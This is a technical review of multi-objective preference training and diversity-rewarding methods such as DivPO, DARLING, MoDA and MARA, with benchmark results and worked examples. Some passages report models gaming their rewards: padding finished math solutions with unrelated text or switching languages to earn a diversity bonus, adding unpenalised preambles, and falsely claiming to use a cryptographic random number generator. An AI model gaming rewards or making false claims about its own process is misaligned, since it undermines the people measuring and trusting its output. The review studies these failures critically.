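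Merging came close to the trade-offs from separate training runs when a 7-billion-parameter model summarised news, with one reward measuring completeness and another factuality. On a measure of the area lost to imperfect trade-offs, where lower is better, merging scored 0.367 and separate training scored 0.340. On summaries of Reddit posts, merging was slightly ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186. In image generation, Rame and colleagues merged models trained on two different measures of beauty. Mixing in 10% or 20% of the second model improved the result even on the first measure.

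Merging did less well in Zhou and colleagues' safety test with simulated feedback, where MODPO consistently beat a merge of two DPO models.

### Do the objectives conflict at all?

Offering a choice of weights makes sense only if the objectives conflict. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) asked in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* whether a developer can tell before training if they do. They paired helpfulness with each of seven other objectives from two datasets. In HelpSteer, people scored each response for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. For verbosity, they trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones by flipping the sign of the margin, for a total of eight settings.

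For each setting, they measured the conflict rate and the correlation between the two objectives. The conflict rate is the share of response pairs, excluding ties, on which the objectives prefer different responses. For the correlation, they had the reference model answer 400 prompts, scored every answer on both objectives with a reward model, and checked whether answers that scored well on one also scored well on the other. Then they trained MODPO models at five or six weights and compared them with the reference model on the same prompts.

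| Second objective | Dataset | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both objectives improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | HelpSteer | 0.98 | 2.7% | all |
| Coherence | HelpSteer | 0.91 | 6.7% | all |
| Complexity | HelpSteer | 0.10 | 20.2% | 2 of 5 |
| Verbosity | HelpSteer | −0.16 | 22.6% | only w = 0.9 |
| Concision | HelpSteer | 0.16 | 77.4% | none |
| Honesty | UltraFeedback | 0.85 | 18.1% | none |
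| Instruction-following | UltraFeedback | 0.88 | 16.4% | none |
| Truthfulness | UltraFeedback | 0.81 | 19.2% | none |

A success in the last column seems to require more than a higher average, presumably a gain too large to be sampling noise. At w = 0.4, the model trained for concision had slightly better averages than the reference on both measures, but the table lists no success.

On HelpSteer, the effect of the weight depended on how often the objectives conflicted. Correctness and coherence rarely conflict with helpfulness, and both rose together with it at every weight. Concision conflicts with helpfulness in 77% of pairs, and changing the weight w traded one for the other. At w = 0.1, answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 for helpfulness, below the reference model's 0.621. At w = 0.9, they averaged 275 words and scored 0.690.

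The correctness result is less impressive than it looks because the two scores have a correlation of 0.98, so they measure nearly the same thing. Unexpectedly, helpfulness fell slightly as its weight rose, declining steadily from a high of 0.702 at a weight of 0.1 to 0.668 at a weight of 0.8. Tsoi and Dönmez trained each model only once, so this could be an accident of training.

### Where the prediction failed

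On the three UltraFeedback pairs, every model scored worse than the reference on the second objective at every weight. This is surprising because the pairs have high correlations and moderate conflict rates, so both objectives should improve together at some weights.

Much of the trouble was that the trained models rambled. Tsoi and Dönmez used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token (a word or word fragment). The reference model's answers averaged 234 words. One instruction-following model averaged 972, and 97% of its answers repeated some sequence of four tokens. When Tsoi and Dönmez regenerated the answers with a repetition penalty, length fell by roughly half on both datasets. The HelpSteer scores hardly changed, but on UltraFeedback helpfulness rose by 0.14 on average and the second objective by 0.13.

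With repetition under control, the models trained for honesty and for instruction-following had higher averages than the reference on both objectives at every weight, as the measurements had predicted. The truthfulness pair remained an exception, because helpfulness rose but truthfulness stayed below the reference model's 0.595 at every weight. This pair also had the lowest correlation and the highest conflict rate of the three, so the measurements at least correctly ranked it last.

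This doesn't settle whether the answers really got better. Penalising repetition also changes what an answer says, and the same reward model scored both versions, so it may simply give repetitive text lower scores. Tsoi and Dönmez say an independent evaluator would be needed to decide.

They suspect that GPT-4's ratings follow length more closely than human ratings do, and conclude that the measurements work only on trustworthy data. That may be right, but the HelpSteer models started from Llama 2 and the UltraFeedback models from Alpaca, and the HelpSteer runs were more than twice as long. The experiment can't separate the effect of AI ratings from these differences.

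A high conflict rate also doesn't guarantee a trade-off. Tsoi and Dönmez retrained the instruction-following reward model using only the pairs on which that objective conflicted with helpfulness. The resulting models came close to trading one objective for the other but didn't quite do so.

### Settings between the trained ones

A user may want a weight for which no model has been trained. Tsoi and Dönmez tested two shortcuts on helpfulness and harmlessness, with models trained at weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. For a target such as 0.3, one shortcut uses the nearest trained model, and the other merges the two neighbouring models in equal parts. They compared both shortcuts with a model trained directly at the target.

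The merged models' scores differed from the directly trained models' by an average of 1.11 points on helpfulness and 1.18 on harm. These errors are around a tenth of the range across all weights, which was about 10.7 points for helpfulness and 15.6 for harm. Using the nearest trained model instead gave a similar error on helpfulness (1.06) but about twice the error on harm (2.32). With only three trained models to choose from, at weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, the errors were 2.01 on helpfulness and 2.79 on harm.

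A merged model can differ from the directly trained one without being worse. The largest gap on helpfulness was at w = 0.9, where the merged model scored 6.81 and the directly trained one scored 4.75. The directly trained models at w = 0.8 and w = 1.0 scored 5.80 and 8.48. Giving helpfulness more weight should not have lowered the score, so the directly trained model at 0.9 looks like an outlier. Because there was only one training run per weight, some of merging's apparent error may be noise in the directly trained models.

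### Options that no weight selects

Even with perfect training, a weighted sum can overlook good compromises. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a mining company with three possible sites. One has only the first mineral, another only the second, and the third some of both but less in total. Their values could be (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The owner may well prefer the mixed site, for instance because different clients want different minerals. All three sites are on the Pareto front, since switching from any one to another means getting less of one mineral.

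With weight w on the first mineral, the sites score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two scores is always at least 5, so the mixed site never ranks first. If its values were (6, 6), it would rank first for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. A weighted sum can select a compromise only if the compromise is at least as good as some average of the extremes.

Metaphors can have the same problem. The river scored 1.0 for clarity and 0.5 for originality, and the weaver scored 0.75 and 1.0. A metaphor with scores of 0.85 and 0.7 would be clearer than the weaver and more original than the river, but no choice of weights would give it the highest combined score.

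Other rules, such as the Tchebycheff rule, can find such options. For each objective, it measures how far an option falls short of the best available value and multiplies that shortfall by the objective's weight. It then picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With equal weights, the largest shortfall is 5 for each extreme site and 3 for the mixed site, so the rule picks the mixed site. Still, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls linear weights "by far the most popular" choice for decision problems with several objectives. MODPO uses them too, though Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences may not combine this way.

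### Flipping a coin

A good reply to this objection is that the company could flip a coin between the first two sites, which gives (5, 5) on average and beats (4, 4) on both minerals. Once coin flips are allowed, the mixed site is no longer on the Pareto front, and the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

The reply holds quite generally. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that linear weights can reach every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if policies must be deterministic. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that with K objectives, randomising between at most K fixed policies is enough. This holds for any rule that judges a policy by its average results and always counts an improvement as better. A language model already samples its answers, so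 it can randomise between policies without an extra mechanism.

This is convincing for the mining company, because it can send its equipment to each site half the time and sell both minerals. But someone who asks a single question gets a single answer. Suppose she asks whether a painkiller is safe with her other medicine, and the objectives are accuracy and readability. Depending on the coin flip, she gets either an accurate answer that she can't understand or a readable one that is wrong. Across a thousand such people the average score is (5, 5), but none of them received a 5 on either objective.

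The disagreement is about whether to average the scores before or after rating them. Suppose an answer is only as good as its weaker side, and a coin flip chooses between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Averaging first gives (5, 5), which rates 5. Rating each answer first gives 0 for both, so the coin flip rates 0, while the plain (4, 4) rates 4. Roijers and colleagues point out the same discrepancy for rewards that arrive one after another, where a nonlinear score of the total differs from the total of the scores. Averaging first is reasonable if one person receives many answers and the good ones make up for the bad, but usually not if that person receives only one.

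Allowing random choices between sites also makes the linear weight harder to use. A company that wants to visit the first site 70% of the time can't set a linear weight to get that result. At w = 0.5, every mixture of the two sites scores 5, so the objective doesn't favor any of them, and at any other weight, always choosing one site scores highest. Qiu and colleagues favor the Tchebycheff rule for this reason. In this example, if the choice is between the two extreme sites, a Tchebycheff weight of 0.7 on the first mineral gives exactly the 70–30 split.

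### Does a choice of weights bring variety?

Once the developer fixes w, each response has one combined score again, and the policy concentrates as it did with the four time metaphors. The model keeps writing about rivers if trained at w = 0.8 and about weavers if trained at w = 0.5.

Some variety can survive at a fixed weight when the weighted scores of different answers tie. Suppose three responses score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives and are equally likely under the reference model, with β = 0.1. At w = 0.5, the optimal policy splits evenly between the two extremes and gives the compromise a probability of about 0.002%. At w = 0.51 the split between the extremes is 88 to 12, and at w = 0.55 the second response has almost disappeared. A developer could not count on hitting such a tie, and the tie restores the other extreme, not the compromise.

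So most of the variety has to come from people using different weights. This works only where the objectives conflict, as with concision, and only if users can change the weights and choose to do so. Everyone who leaves them alone gets the same model. Changing the weights also varies only what the objectives measure. Shifting weight from clarity towards originality may replace the river comparison with the weaver, but no setting favours a comparison that scores a little worse on both.

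A company could instead pick a weight at random for each user, which would make answers vary across users even if nobody changed the weight themselves. This is harmless if the weight controls how often the model uses metaphors, but if it controls accuracy or safety, some users would get less accurate or less safe answers by chance.

None of these experiments counted how many different ideas the models produced across weights. Tsoi and Dönmez could not have seen variety within a model, because they used greedy decoding, which normally gives the same answer each time a prompt is repeated. Rame and colleagues warn that if people choose their own settings, models fitted to individual preferences may reinforce each person's biases and narrow the information they see. Each person could then read less varied answers even though the society has more varied models.

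## DARLING and MoDA: paying a model for answers that differ

Putting more weight on originality or honesty affects variety only by accident, because neither objective involves comparing a model's answers with one another. Several research groups have therefore added difference to the reward, so that a response scores higher if the model's other responses to the same prompt lack its idea. But a model can easily produce something different by writing gibberish, so these methods also need a rule for combining difference with quality.

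### Preferring the unusual answer

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which responses it compares. When developers apply DPO to a model's own outputs, they usually mark the highest-scoring response in a batch as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The paper's method, DivPO, marks the most unusual of the high-scoring responses as preferred and the most typical of the low-scoring ones as rejected. A threshold ρ sets which responses count as high-scoring or low-scoring. If scores run from 0 to 10 and ρ is 20%, any response that scores at least 8 can be the preferred one.

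In one test, Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B ten thousand times for a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. The original model gave the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. DivPO produced up to 45.6% more unique attributes than ordinary DPO, without a loss of quality. This was an easy case because every correctly formatted answer had the same reward, so DivPO could favor unusual answers without giving up any reward.

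### DARLING multiplies quality by difference

In September 2025, Li and colleagues published DARLING (Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning), a version of GRPO developed at Meta. It samples eight responses per prompt and scores them in a new way:

1. A reward model rates the quality of each response.
2. A classifier compares the responses in pairs and sorts the group into semantic classes.
3. Each response gets a diversity value, which is the share of the other responses that belong to a different class.
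4. The response's reward is its quality rating multiplied by its diversity value.

For n responses, this gives

reward(yᵢ) = r(yᵢ) · (number of responses in other classes)/(n − 1)

In a group containing each of the four metaphors about time once, the two rivers belong to the same class. Each differs from two of the three other responses and so keeps two-thirds of its quality score, which gives rewards of 0.60 and 0.59. The weaver and the nonsense each differ from all the others, so they keep their full scores of 0.80 and 0.20. The average reward is 0.55, so training now raises the weaver's probability most and lowers the nonsense's.

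The reward for an idea falls as the idea becomes more common. Suppose the model writes only river metaphors, which score 0.90, and weaver metaphors, which score 0.80. If a share p of its answers are rivers, a river earns 0.90 · (1 − p) on average and a weaver earns 0.80 · p. These are equal at p = 0.53, so training should settle at about 53% rivers and 47% weavers, with both earning about 0.42. This ignores the KL penalty, which is tiny here (β = 0.001). Nonsense can earn at most 0.20, so it disappears. With ten equally common metaphors that all score 0.80, each would earn 0.72, so a new metaphor scoring 0.70 would not spread.

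The calculation assumes positive scores. Standard GRPO depends only on the gaps between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing, but DARLING also depends on where zero is. A response scoring −2 moves closer to zero, and so does better, if it repeats what the others have said. DARLING rescales only the diversity value, so this problem can occur whenever a reward model gives negative scores.

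### More variety and better answers

Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from WildChat. They measured quality with AlpacaEval, in which a GPT-4o judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo, with a correction for length. They measured variety with NoveltyBench's count of semantic classes.

| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|
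| Llama 3.1, 8B | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| with GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
| with DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 |
| with DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| with GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| with DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

On the smaller model, GRPO cut the number of distinct answers by more than half, while DARLING kept it about the same. The larger model started with much less variety, and DARLING increased it. Quality also rose more with DARLING than with GRPO on both models. Li and colleagues attribute the larger quality gain to exploration, since a model that keeps trying different answers finds more good ones to reinforce.

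The exception was a set of difficult mathematics and programming questions from Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an automatic judge. The smaller model's win rate on these was 31.1% with DARLING and 33.9% with GRPO, a difference within the margins of error.

The variety figures call for some caution because the reward and the test use related classifiers. Li and colleagues trained theirs on the same human labels as NoveltyBench's classifier, and the two are about equally accurate. If both make the same mistakes, a model can exploit those mistakes to earn a higher reward and also score well on the test.

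In the published examples, the 70B model's answers vary more after training. Asked where to shop for a leather wallet, it originally replied "Amazon" all four times. After training, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice. Asked to pick a number between 1 and 100, it went from 53 every time to 53, 73, 67 and 53. But unlike the original answers, three of the four new ones claimed that the number came from a cryptographically strong random number generator, though nothing in the experiment gave the model one.

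### Competition mathematics

In mathematics, a wrong solution scores 0, and multiplying by its diversity value leaves it at 0, so only correct solutions can gain from being different. For this test, Li and colleagues trained another classifier to recognise whether two solutions use the same strategy. Its labels came from a language model, so its 89% accuracy measures agreement with that model rather than with mathematicians.

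They applied GRPO and DARLING separately to two of Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on four sets of competition problems. With one attempt per problem, the smaller model solved 26.9% after DARLING and 23.4% after GRPO. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% after DARLING and 53.4% after GRPO. The larger model solved 10.2 percentage points more with DARLING than with GRPO at 128 attempts. For a single attempt, the paper's text reports a gain of 1.9 points, but the results for the individual competitions average 3.9.

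*DeepSeekMath* had found no gain from GRPO when only one of many attempts needed to be right. Here, GRPO raised the smaller model's average at 128 attempts from 50.2% to 53.4%, but it did slightly worse than the untrained model on two of the four competitions. DARLING beat the untrained model on all four. Three of the competitions have only 30 problems each, so solving one more problem in any of them raises the average by 0.8 points.

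### How much of the gain comes from the diversity reward

Unlike the GRPO baseline, DARLING also omits the division by the group's standard deviation. Li and colleagues tested the two changes separately on the 8B model.

| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | kept | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | removed | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
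| Quality × difference | kept | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × difference | removed | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

DARLING beats standard GRPO by 6.4 points on AlpacaEval, but it beats GRPO without the division by only 2.6. More than half of the improvement therefore comes from removing the division. On creative writing, DARLING and GRPO without the division score almost the same. The evidence that rewarding variety improves the quality of ordinary chat answers is weaker than the comparison with standard GRPO suggests.

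The model needed the diversity reward to produce varied answers, but the reward worked much better without dividing by the standard deviation. This is probably because the division gives every group of answers about the same influence on the model. If a group holds eight different and equally original answers, they differ only slightly in quality, and the division magnifies these small gaps until they count as much as the large gaps in a group with seven copies of one idea. The model is then pushed strongly towards the top-scoring idea when its answers are already varied.

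The choice between multiplying and adding mattered less. When Li and colleagues put quality and difference on the same scale and added them, the model gave 5.23 distinct answers and had an AlpacaEval win rate of 53.2%. They prefer multiplication mainly because it needs no rescaling and no weight to tune.

### Different words instead of different ideas

Detecting repetition with a classifier takes a lot of compute, so Li and colleagues also tried a simpler measure, which rewards a response for the share of its four-word sequences that appear in no other response in the group. The 8B model trained with this reward learned to vary its wording more than its ideas. It scored about as well as DARLING on quality but gave only 3.59 distinct answers.

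In mathematics, the shortcut reduced accuracy on a single attempt to 22.5%, slightly below GRPO's 23.4%. The model often earned the diversity reward by switching to another language or by adding comments after it had finished the problem. One solution gave its final answer and then added sections on what had been tough and what the writer had learned. The checking program assessed only the mathematical answer, so the extra text wasn't penalized, and its many unique word sequences raised the diversity reward.

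*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sun, Chai and colleagues, 2025) rewards unfamiliarity one token at a time. A small network predicts the language model's internal state after the next token. The larger the network's error, the larger the bonus, but a token that was the model's most probable choice gets no bonus. As the network learns, familiar continuations stop getting the bonus.

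On summaries of Reddit posts, ordinary RLHF cut the share of distinct word sequences in Gemma-2B's output from 0.404 to 0.213, and the curiosity bonus raised it to 0.284. Semantic similarity between summaries rose from 0.538 to 0.702 under RLHF, and the bonus lowered it only to 0.672. The bonus therefore recovered 37% of the lost diversity in wording but only 18% of the lost diversity in meaning. Quality, as measured by the reward model, didn't fall.

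### MoDA gives the model six roles

A different safeguard is to reward difference only when a response is good enough. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) caps the diversity reward and gives it only to correct solutions. *GARDO* (2025) raises the reward for unusual generated images only when they are also high-quality. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA (Mode-Conditioned Diversity Alignment), which applies a similar quality requirement to open questions, where no program can check the answer.

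MoDA also changes the prompt. During training, the same model answers each question six times, once under each of six instructions from "You are role 1" to "You are role 6". The numbers have no meaning at first, but each response gets a higher reward for being unlike the other five, which encourages the model to give a different kind of answer for each number. After training, an operator can use the roles to get a varied set of answers, or leave them out to get one ordinary answer.

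The reward for each response is

reward = λ_q · quality + λ_d · gate · distance + penalties

The gate is 1 if the response reaches a quality threshold and 0 if it doesn't. To set the threshold for a prompt, the method scores five responses from the original model and computes

threshold = lowest score + α · (highest score − average score)

Suppose the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and α is 0.5. The threshold is 2 + 0.5 · (8 − 5) = 3.5, so four of the five original responses would pass. With these numbers, the gate rejects only answers worse than most of the original responses, and a new answer can pass without improving on them. The separate quality term rewards better answers, though it levels off once a response is well above the threshold.

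The distance is (1 − cosine similarity)/2 between a response's embedding and the nearest of the other five. Because only the nearest neighbour counts, a response with an exact copy earns no distance reward. If three roles write the same river sentence and three write the same weaver sentence, none of the six responses earns any. DARLING would still give each of them three-fifths of its quality score.

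The penalties cover excessive length, answers in the wrong language, and text that mentions the role numbers or breaks the expected format. With GLM-4-9B, one of the three models tested, language switching was so severe that the penalty's weight had to rise at least a hundredfold.

### What MoDA gained and where it failed

The main tests used Qwen3-8B, which can answer directly or, in its thinking setting, write out hidden reasoning first. Each test sampled ten answers per prompt, rotating through the roles. In HypoBench, the model proposes hypotheses that would explain a set of data. In PreScience, it writes the title and abstract of a plausible future paper, given earlier research. The table shows the mean embedding distance and the quality score before and after training.

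| Task | Distance, no thinking | Quality, no thinking | Distance, thinking | Quality, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-Chat | 0.132 → 0.482 | – | 0.136 → 0.909 | – |
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
| HypoBench | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| PreScience | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

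When the model answered without thinking first, MoDA made answers much more varied on three of the four tasks, though quality fell slightly on HypoBench. On PreScience, variety barely changed and quality also fell slightly. PreScience is an awkward test here because its quality score measures how closely a proposal resembles the paper researchers actually wrote, and ten original proposals can't all resemble the same paper.

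With thinking, the distances are suspiciously large. A mean distance of 0.909 on Infinity-Chat corresponds to a similarity of about 0.09, slightly lower than Jiang and colleagues found between answers to unrelated questions. They may have used a different embedding model, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but answers this far apart probably don't address the question in any ordinary way.

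The fall in NoveltyBench quality from 4.90 to 3.39 supports this suspicion. NoveltyBench's score normally rises when more of the answers are new, so the individual answers must have become considerably worse. *Forty Shades of Blue* doesn't measure the quality of the varied answers on Infinity-Chat. It instead reports the model's accuracy on seven general benchmarks, measured without the roles.

GLM-4-9B's quality score on NoveltyBench also fell from 4.14 to 2.70. The model had started to open its answers with preambles such as "As a model", which the reward model didn't penalize. Deleting them raised the score to 3.30, so the preambles explain less than half of the drop.

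Surprisingly, training for variety also raised accuracy on the general benchmarks, from 62.9% to 73.2% with thinking turned off. Two multiple-choice tests, on common sense and on popular misconceptions, account for 8.7 of the 10.3 points. DivPO and DARLING also raised scores on both tests, so the model before this training may simply have been bad at giving its answer in the expected form. Scores rose by about two points on school mathematics and did not improve on general knowledge.

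### The gate, the weights and the roles

*Forty Shades of Blue* also tests versions of MoDA with parts removed. All the versions below started from Qwen3-8B without thinking and trained for two epochs (passes through the data) instead of the main model's four, which is why the full version of MoDA has a distance of only 0.257 here.

| Version | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Distance on Infinity-Chat |
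|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, roles only in the prompt | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality reward only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity reward only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Added, diversity weight 1 | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Added, diversity weight 10 | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Added, diversity weight 100 | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| One role for all responses | 69.0% | 69.9% | 0.239 |
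| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

When difference was the only reward, the model's answers had almost nothing in common, and it got nearly 90% of the benchmark questions wrong. Adding the quality and difference rewards together without a gate worked tolerably when difference had a weight of 1, but led to the same collapse at a weight of 10. MoDA uses a weight of 100, so the gate allows a much stronger incentive for variety.

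Adding the two rewards can work if their scales are right, which may explain the apparent conflict with DARLING, where adding did nearly as well as multiplying. DARLING rescaled both rewards to have the same spread before adding them, whereas the versions in the table only raise the weight on difference. A safe weight is hard to find, and there are no results for any weight between 1 and 10.

The roles add less variety than one might expect from the design. With a single role for every response, the distance is 0.239, close to MoDA's 0.257. The roles may matter more with longer training, but the table can't show that. They do seem to contain the damage when training goes wrong. The model trained only for difference still answered 61.1% of the benchmark questions correctly when given no role, barely less than the original model.

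### Is the extra variety real?

MoDA's training reward and the distances in these tables both come from sentence embeddings. A model can increase these distances without producing new ideas, for example by changing the format, tone or amount of detail. In one published example, the request is for a cocktail made with rum. The original model gives a piña colada or, wrongly, a tequila margarita. MoDA's roles produce a mojito and five apparently invented drinks, including "The Midnight Mallard", and one role presents its recipe as an entry in the library of a fictional world. The drinks are different, but some of the measured distance comes from the storytelling around them.

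For a less closely related measure, *Forty Shades of Blue* trained a discriminator, a small network that estimates whether two responses are meaningfully distinct. On Infinity-Chat without thinking, the discriminator's score rose 18%, from 0.400 to 0.472, while embedding distance rose 265%.

The percentages exaggerate the disagreement because the discriminator's scores cover only part of its scale. Even the version trained purely for difference, whose answers were about as different from one another as possible, scored only 0.656. Measured against that ceiling, MoDA achieved 28% of the possible increase on the discriminator and 41% on embedding distance. The discriminator therefore shows a real but smaller gain. It also isn't fully independent, because its input is embeddings from another model and its training labels came from a third model instead of from people.

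Counting answers by name avoids the problem. In 100 requests to name a shade of blue, MoDA gave 40 different shades and the original model gave 18. That is strong evidence for one question, but similar counts across many questions would be more convincing than any of the embedding distances.

### Questions with one right answer

On factual questions, DARLING can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. Suppose seven of eight responses correctly name Mexico as the largest Spanish-speaking country and score 0.90 each, while the eighth says Argentina and scores 0.30. Each correct answer differs from only one of the seven others, so its reward is 0.90/7, or 0.13. The wrong answer differs from all seven others, so it keeps its full 0.30, and training makes it more probable. By the same calculation as for rivers and weavers, the model should settle at 75% Mexico and 25% Argentina. This can't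 happen on math problems where wrong answers score exactly 0, but reward models for open conversation rarely give a score that low.

*Forty Shades of Blue* compared MoDA with DARLING by training Qwen3-8B with both. When DARLING used MoDA's mixture of training prompts, the model's average accuracy on the general benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 57.9%. With the WildChat prompts that Li and colleagues had used, the average was 62.7%, but gains on other tests had offset a drop from 82% to 55% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

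Li and colleagues' own results don't suggest a loss this large, but they didn't test general knowledge, and they used Llama models for everything except mathematics. The comparison also comes from the developers of a competing method, who had less reason to tune DARLING well. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison.

Some of the results fit the Mexico example. After training on MoDA's mixture, the DARLING model answered 63% of MMLU questions correctly in one attempt and 95% within five, compared with 82% and 92% for the original model. It seems to have kept the right answers but mixed them with wrong ones, although guessing contributes to the 95% because each question has only a few options. This explanation doesn't fit a test of following precise instructions, where accuracy fell from 78% to 53% in one attempt and was only 57% within five.

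MoDA largely avoids the problem. Even with the roles switched on, the two-epoch version answered 71.6% of the benchmark questions correctly, so it varied its answers much less where only one was right. The operator can also omit the roles for factual questions, though someone has to decide which questions those are. If a chat assistant never sends the model a role, its users get the standard mode, and *Forty Shades of Blue* didn't test how varied MoDA's answers are in that mode.

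### The models tested

All of these experiments used fairly small models. DivPO used Llama-3.1-8B, MoDA used models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and the curiosity experiments used models of 1 to 7 billion. DARLING used the largest, with chat models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and mathematics models of 4 and 14 billion. The 70B result is encouraging because the gains didn't shrink with size, but it comes from a single model.

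These rewards compare a response only with the same model's other responses, not with those of other companies' models. Two companies could therefore train their models this way and end up with the same ten metaphors about time. *Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest to testing this. It plots metaphors about time from MoDA and 23 other models on a two-dimensional map of their embeddings, and MoDA's cover a larger area. The map doesn't show how many of MoDA's ideas were missing from the other models' responses.

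## MARA and inverse probability scaling: changing the distribution that training aims at

DARLING and MoDA need something to judge whether two answers differ, and a model can learn to exploit that judge. Other methods don't need one. The standard objective has an exact solution, so researchers can choose the distribution of answers they want and then work out which rewards would make it the solution.

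GX-Chen and colleagues change the distribution that training aims at because they think a model that keeps repeating one answer has usually solved the problem its developers set. On their account, a better algorithm would only get the model to that answer sooner. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of their paper, states that the objective causes mode collapse "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used".

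### Training as matching a target

The standard objective can be rewritten as a distance from its own best policy, π*:

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so increasing the left-hand side is the same as moving π closer to π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) made this point several years before the recent work on collapse.

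It follows that a developer can aim at any distribution p that the reference model covers. Set the reward to

r(y) = β · log(p(y)/π_ref(y))

and the best policy, π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), becomes p(y) exactly. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind in a toy problem with two peaks. It pays for answers that the reference model gives too rarely and charges for those it gives too often. The difficulty is that nobody can write down the ideal p for real text.

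An entropy bonus, which pays the policy for spreading its probability out, changes the target more crudely. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a bonus of strength η gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η))

If η equals β, a river metaphor that started nine times as common as an equally good weaver metaphor ends up three times as common. But the bonus also halves the exponent that separates good answers from bad ones, so the model produces more nonsense.

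### Why the forward penalty isn't enough

Several researchers have instead replaced the usual reverse KL penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), with the forward one, KL(π_ref ‖ π). Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. When a single bell curve is fitted to a distribution with two peaks, reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while forward KL stretches it over both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this happens because one bell curve can't match two peaks. A distribution flexible enough to match the target exactly will do so under either divergence.

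As a penalty, the forward divergence also changes the target itself, to

π*(y) = β · π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. For the four metaphors about time, with β = 0.01, the first river gets 86.3%, the reworded river 10.9%, the weaver 2.4% and the nonsense 0.4%. That is much kinder to the weaver than the usual penalty, which left it 0.004%, but 97% of the answers are still about rivers. When two answers have equal scores, their denominators are equal too, so the reference model's ratio survives just as it does under the usual penalty.

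*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same formula. It also shows that the forward penalty has the same best policy as the usual penalty does when each score r is replaced by −β · log(Λ − r) plus a constant. Switching penalties is therefore one way of reshaping the rewards, and there's no reason to expect it to be the best one.

Other researchers still attribute the loss of diversity to the direction of the divergence. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the "zero-forcing" reverse KL, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* gives a similar explanation. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have neglected other divergences as a remedy.

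Part of this disagreement comes from two different uses of the forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues criticise it as a penalty for moving away from the reference model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* approximates it as a distance to a target built from each group of sampled answers, and the criticism doesn't apply to that use. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the two uses aren't equivalent, because the gradient of the forward-penalised objective is not, in general, a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed target.

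The direction of the divergence matters only when a network can't fit its target distribution exactly. It then determines which errors the network makes, as in Dymetman's example of the accurate but repetitive policy.

### How MARA adjusts the rewards

GX-Chen and colleagues' own method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), aims to make every good answer equally likely. It needs a threshold τ for what counts as good, and it changes the rewards in each sampled batch as follows:

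1. Among the responses that score at least τ, find the one most likely under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
2. Leave the reward of every response below τ alone.
3. Give every response y at or above τ the reward r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

Put the new reward into the formula for the best policy, and π_ref(y) cancels:

π_ref(y) · exp(r(z)/β + log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

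The right-hand side doesn't depend on y, so every answer above the threshold gets the same probability.

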